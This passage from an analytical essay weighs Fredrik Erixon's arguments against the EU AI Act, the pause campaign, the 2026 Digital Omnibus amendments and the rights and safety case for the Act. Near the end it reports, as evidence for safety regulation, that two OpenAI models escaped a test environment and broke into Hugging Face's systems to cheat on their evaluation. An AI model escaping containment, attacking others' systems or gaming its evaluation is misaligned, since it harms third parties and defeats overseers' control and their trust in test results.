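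But he was speaking while the EU was deciding how far to relax the AI Act, so he had a reason to make the threat sound serious. Siemens, which was among ECIPE's donors in 2022, also had other reasons to invest abroad. It had recently spent about $15 billion on two American software companies, Altair and Dotmatics. A few weeks before the interview, it held an AI summit in Beijing, and Forrester analysts quoted by All About Industries took the location as a sign of how central China had become to its plans. Markeviciute (2026) writes that American tax cuts are also drawing factories away from Europe.

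### Timing and rival explanations

The most serious objection to Erixon's account is that the gap is older than the laws, as his and Guinea's own figures from 2024 show. In the late 1990s, the United States and 12 EU countries devoted similar shares of their investment, between 4% and 5%, to information and communication equipment. By 2015–2020, the American share had risen by almost 16 percentage points and the European share by 3. They also calculate that digital services contributed on average six times as much to American growth as to European growth, excluding years when the contribution was negative. That series runs from 2000 to 2018, the year the GDPR took effect.

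Erixon doesn't deny this. He and Guinea write that evidence of Europe's lag has been accumulating "for decades" and describe regulation as a factor "exacerbating" it. ECIPE's *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness* likewise gives underinvestment as the main reason for the gap between the European and American technology sectors. Erixon could add that Europe already regulated data under a 1995 directive, before the GDPR, and that the newer laws were added to business rules that were already fairly strict. Those older rules may well have contributed to the gap, but none of the evidence above measures by how much.

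In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to causes other than digital regulation: a fragmented single market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, a culture that discourages risk, and a failure to attract foreign talent. She argues that Europe could regulate technology firmly and still innovate if it fixed these problems.

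The dominance of American companies in European markets gives her argument some support, since they follow the same EU rules as everyone else there. On Erixon's model, those companies grew large under lighter rules at home and can now afford to comply. This explanation fits today's AI start-ups better than the internet companies of the 2000s, which won their position before the GDPR existed.

Low investment in research may be part of Erixon's explanation rather than an alternative to it. *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank that specialises in regulation, finds that a key reason for Europe's lag is that private research spending is low and concentrated in industries such as cars and chemicals. Erixon says much the same and treats regulation as one reason the spending is low. But Europe's small pension funds and shortage of venture capital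 would hold investment back even if the EU repealed every digital law, and Erixon also wants to reform capital markets.

The fragmented single market is the explanation for the gap that best fits the evidence, and ECIPE has documented it well. Guinea and colleagues report that barriers to entry in Portugal are five times as high as in Sweden on an OECD index, and that national differences have narrowed little since 2018. A company that sells a digital service across borders must adapt it to each country's rules, so it loses much of software's advantage of serving each additional customer at almost no cost.

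These barriers are also regulation, so they support Erixon's general view that rules hold Europe back. But they are mostly national rules, and EU law can remedy them. Without the AI Act, member states could pass 27 different AI laws.

Skills and energy explain less of the gap. Erixon and colleagues observed in 2022 that German consumers were close to the international frontier in their use of digital technology, while German companies were far from it. A lack of basic digital skills is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, although companies may still be short of specialists. Expensive energy hurts manufacturers and raises the cost of running data centres, but Europe's shortfall in research is greatest in software, and most software companies use little energy. Denmark and Sweden have succeeded with high taxes, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in ECIPE's *Europe's misguided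 obsession with bureaucracy* that high taxes are quietly killing competitiveness.

Research on the total burden of regulation provides better evidence that it matters. According to the OECD (2026), compliance in Europe takes up twice as much labour as research and development, and high compliance costs contribute to slower productivity growth. OECD Ecoscope's *Time for a regulatory reset* (2025) reports that across American states between 2012 and 2023, the average increase in compliance costs was associated with about 0.5% lower labour productivity and a fall of 0.4 percentage points in young firms' share of employment.

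This supports Erixon's point that rules accumulate and fits his concern for young firms. Europe's regulatory burden may also have grown faster than America's. But even an effect several times as large would explain only a small part of the gap in output per hour, which is more than 20%. The OECD's figures also cover all regulation, from building permits to banking.

The total burden is also weak evidence about any single law, because a rule's effect on innovation depends on its design. CERRE's *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026) argues that regulation can encourage innovation when companies can realistically develop or adopt alternatives, and that rules which only make existing activities more expensive are unlikely to raise productivity. By that standard, Busch's objection to duplicate rules for machinery is a stronger argument for changing the AI Act than Europe's productivity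 gap is.

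## Pausing, revising or replacing the AI Act

### Why Erixon thinks a delay isn't enough

By autumn 2025, many companies and several governments wanted the EU to "stop the clock" on the AI Act by postponing its deadlines without changing the duties it imposes. Erixon replied in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?* that a pause "does not mean improving it, it just means delaying its implementation". In the second half of the title, he asks why the EU shouldn't cancel the Act and present a better regulation.

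Silicon Continent's post *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* was prompted by an interview with Gabriele Mazzini, and quotes parts of it. Mazzini led the drafting of the AI Act at the European Commission, which he has since left. He spoke to the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* on 12 September 2025. When ChatGPT appeared, the Council, where the member states' governments meet, was a week away from settling its position on the draft law. Under "enormous time pressure", legislators added a chapter on GPAI models to a nearly finished text without adapting its older risk categories. Mazzini would now either stop the Act and undo the parts that already apply, or change it substantially. He also doubts that the EU should regulate AI as a technology at all, and thinks it would have done better to close specific legal gaps.

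Erixon says ChatGPT was launched in early 2024, but OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 (Mazzini, 2025, *EU AI Act*, slide presentation). This mistake makes legislators look more hurried than they were. They adopted the Act in spring 2024, so they had well over a year to decide what to do about ChatGPT, rather than a few months. That was still quick for a new chapter on an unfamiliar technology.

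Beyond the GPAI chapter, Erixon also sees "big problems around basic regulatory and legal concepts" and doubts that a law about one fast-changing technology can put many different kinds of rights into practice. He gives no example, but Silicon Continent has one from education. An American entrepreneur was building software that adapts lessons to what each child finds difficult, and said he wouldn't enter the European market because the product would soon be illegal there. In fact the Act would treat it as a high-risk system, which is legal if the provider meets the duties. Only one feature, inferring pupils' emotions, is banned. The example shows that the high-risk category can deter a useful product, but many parents would want somebody to check software that steers a child's schooling.

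Erixon accepts two arguments for a pause. Many companies don't know what the Act requires of them, and they may not invest in AI if they can't tell whether their products will be legal. More time would let officials and standards bodies explain the rules. Europe also has to catch up in AI investment and use, and he says countries with muddled and restrictive regulation rarely do. A pause could help persuade investors that Europe is a good place to develop AI.

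He then objects that a pause of one or two years is too short for either purpose. This is convincing about catching up, since Europe is much further behind than that, but less so about uncertainty, because standards bodies might well finish their work in two years. Cancelling the Act could even prolong the uncertainty. The Act took more than three years to enter into force after the Commission proposed it in April 2021, and Erixon doesn't say which rules should apply while the EU writes a replacement.

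More broadly, Erixon argues that the AI Act is only one of the laws that affect AI. The GDPR restricts the data that developers can use for training, and he says companies have cited the Data Act and the DMA as reasons for keeping new AI services out of Europe. He therefore wants the EU to review all the rules affecting AI and the data economy together. His "hunch" is that delaying or changing the AI Act alone won't have much effect on technology or the economy.

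That is hard to reconcile with Erixon's April 2026 article, in which he used the counts of departed companies as evidence against the AI Act. He had already begun his own count when he wrote the 2025 post, but he didn't mention it there.

Both claims could be true, because a hundred start-ups are a tiny part of the EU economy and companies that have left may not return when the law improves. But if the AI Act drove them out, changing it should at least keep others from leaving. If other laws would still push companies out, the AI Act was only part of the reason and the counts overstate its role. If the hunch is right, cancelling the Act, as Erixon's title proposes, would also achieve little unless the EU reformed the other laws too.

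### The campaign to stop the clock

The campaign began because the duties for many high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that would show companies how to comply weren't ready. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that in early June 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the EU shouldn't rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were late. VinciWorks' *Growing pressure to delay EU AI Act as member states speak out* reports that Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson called the Act "confusing" and became the first EU head of government to support a pause.

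Companies also called for a pause. Sifted's *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act* describes a June letter from dozens of start-ups and investors. In July, Markeviciute writes, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked von der Leyen for a "two-year clock-stop". The Commission rejected these calls and promised to simplify the rules instead.

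In September 2025 Draghi asked for something narrower, a pause to the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks". He said that the first rules had taken effect "without major complications" and that codes of practice, which most major developers had signed, had clarified responsibilities. He seemed fairly content with how the GPAI rules were working, though he had criticised their computing threshold a year earlier. Mazzini, by contrast, thought legislators had gone most wrong in the GPAI chapter. Erixon found fault with both the high-risk and GPAI rules and described the drafting of the GPAI code as "tormenting".

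Draghi's proposal also has a weakness, because officials can learn only so much about the drawbacks of rules that nobody has to follow yet. Thibault Schrepel, a legal scholar, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) that a pause exposes design flaws without repairing them. He wants the EU to build in ways to track the Act's good and bad effects and adjust as they emerge. His view is close to Erixon's but more specific about the remedy.

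The missing standards eventually led the Commission to propose a delay. Denmark, which held the Council's rotating presidency, kept pressing for a pause. "If they can't comply, what's the point?" its minister asked, in Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. In September the Commission put off its decision on a pause, partly because member states were late in setting up their supervisory authorities, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back*. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would delay the high-risk duties.

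### What the EU adopted

The European Parliament backed its own version of the AI amendments in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Erixon and Guinea welcomed this as a vote "to pause and reform the AI Act" and listed it among several opportunities the EU could build on. This doesn't necessarily mean Erixon had changed his mind about pauses, because Parliament also wanted to relax some duties, such as those for products that sector laws already cover.

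Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

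*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, states in its preamble that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because standards and national authorities were late. This is essentially the first of the two arguments for a pause that Erixon had accepted. The preamble describes the changes as "targeted" and says they don't reduce the level of protection.

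| Duty or power | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk systems on the list of uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| The same marking duty for newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
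| The Commission's power to fine GPAI providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The companies had asked for a two-year delay and got 16 months for listed uses and 12 for products. Another concession may matter as much. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This spares companies from recertifying old products but also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline.

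Some of the amendments change the substance of the Act, and they largely address the complaint by Roland Busch of Siemens about duplicate rules for machinery. Most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to machines. The Commission must instead write matching safety requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will have one main law to follow, though the level of protection should stay the same. For other products, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where sector rules already protect people equally well, so that it can limit overlapping duties.

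Legislators also rewrote the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. According to the preamble, software that only assists users, improves performance or automates a task doesn't perform a safety function. But the new definition still covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property, so providers will keep having to make difficult judgements.

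Employers also no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support such understanding. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, becomes the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model. That should reduce the risk that national authorities apply the Act differently to the same chatbot.

The duties of GPAI providers stayed much as they were, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can now demand documents, evaluate the most advanced models, request access to them and fine providers that don't comply. The unit responsible had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes also began on 2 August.

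Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that businesses welcomed the later deadlines, but industry associations wanted more changes for industrial AI, and consumer advocates feared weaker protection. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels only gained time. This judgment is too harsh on the machinery rules but fair for hiring and credit software, whose developers will face almost the same duties in December 2027 that they would have faced in August 2026.

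### How much of this Erixon wanted

Erixon got little of what he called for in his 2025 post. The EU didn't cancel the Act or start work on a replacement, and both delays fall within the one to two years he had called too short. Companies have more time to learn what the Act requires, but this will help them only if the standards arrive. Some of the guidance will come late, as the Commission has until August 2027 to explain how the Act fits with sector laws on products.

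Legislators clarified the safety component, a basic concept in the law, but kept the Act's ranking of risks and its approach to rights, and barely changed the chapter on general-purpose AI. In April 2026, before the final deal, Erixon doubted that a less burdensome AI Act would stop companies from leaving. He might give some credit to the later machinery changes, since they remove an overlap between two laws.

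The EU has gone furthest towards his wider review, at least formally. The Commission is carrying out a digital fitness check, a review of how EU digital laws work together, and was consulting on it in March 2026. It appears not to have published conclusions yet. Its *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, from November 2026, reports no result and promises more "deep cleaning" of digital legislation.

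Reform of the GDPR is also unfinished. The Commission put its GDPR amendments in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, and the Council settled its position on them only on 22 October 2026. Duball reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that Parliament and the Council haven't begun negotiations. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection, hopes that Parliament will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, but a parliamentary adviser expects it to take longer.

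Meanwhile the Commission has proposed two more digital laws. The KIDS Act, presented in September 2026, would restrict children's use of social media, and the Digital Fairness Act, presented in November, would limit some interactions with AI chatbots. McGrath argues that these laws fill gaps and give businesses the confidence to invest. Erixon had complained that the EU kept adding digital laws without understanding how they worked together. Each new law may be justified, but the Commission proposed both before reporting the results of its review, which supports his complaint.

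### The case for keeping the Act

Defenders of the AI Act also argue that it gives companies legal certainty. In Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026), a European official concedes that Europe can be slow and inflexible, but points out that it has "one AI Act for 450 million people" while American companies face different laws in different states. Every revision reduces this advantage. A company that prepared for August 2026 has paid for lawyers and testing that its rivals could put off, and after one delay the rivals may expect another. When the Commission was considering a pause, Zenner and Hallensleben urged the EU to stay the course in *Don't abandon our values*.

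The Council claims that the amendments as a whole provide "greater legal certainty", in a statement reproduced in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. That is plausible for companies that had no standards to work from. It would be much less plausible for a full replacement of the Act, which would leave even well-prepared companies guessing about the rules for years.

Some defenders reject the economic case against the Act altogether. Carme Artigas, a UN adviser who helped negotiate the Act for Spain, denies that it is pushing companies abroad. In Science|Business' *EU is 'losing the narrative battle' over AI Act, says UN adviser*, she says that the United States promotes this claim to discourage investment in Europe and make its start-ups cheaper to buy. She is guessing at American motives, and her guess doesn't explain why any company left. An opinion article in Fortune (2025) argues more convincingly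 that Europe should keep its AI safeguards and cut the red tape that hinders start-ups across the single market. It adds that the companies using the GPAI code will mostly be global giants. If so, cancelling the GPAI chapter would do little for the small European companies that Erixon most wants to help.

The rights argument concerns the high-risk duties. The European Commission points out that people often can't find out why an AI system reached a decision, so someone refused a job or a public benefit may be unable to show that the decision was unfair. Existing laws offer some protection, such as the GDPR's right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions, but the Commission considers them insufficient. The delay means that job applicants and borrowers will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection, and possibly longer still if the employer or bank uses an older system.

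The safety argument is mainly about the most advanced models. It became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. According to Stan, the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their evaluation. Stan calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's systems.

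The attack is good evidence that advanced models can do serious harm without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence that the AI Act prevents such harm. Since August 2025, the Act had required providers of new GPAI models with systemic risk to assess and reduce serious risks, though the Commission couldn't yet fine them. The Act applies to models on the EU market, so it is less certain to cover a model that a company is still testing. With 36 people, the Commission's unit will struggle to check every leading developer closely. These are reasons to strengthen enforcement, and perhaps to extend it to internal testing, but they don't suggest that Europe would be safer without the duties.

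Draghi wanted to pause the high-risk duties, which mostly concern uses such as hiring and medical devices, so the attack had little relevance to his proposal. The EU postponed those duties while still supervising advanced models. Cancelling the whole Act would also remove the duties on advanced models, so the attack is a stronger objection to Erixon's position than to Draghi's.

In the 2025 post and his two articles from spring 2026, Erixon doesn't answer the safety argument. He comes closest when he remarks that Europe already regulates many forms of AI output through ordinary market, risk and consumer law. That is a reasonable reply about a faulty product or a misleading advertisement, where a court can compensate the victim afterwards, but a poor one about a model that attacks another company's computers, because ordinary consumer law doesn't require a developer to test for that danger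 beforehand. Erixon could argue that a better regulation would cover such risks with fewer burdens on everyone else, but he hasn't said what it would contain.
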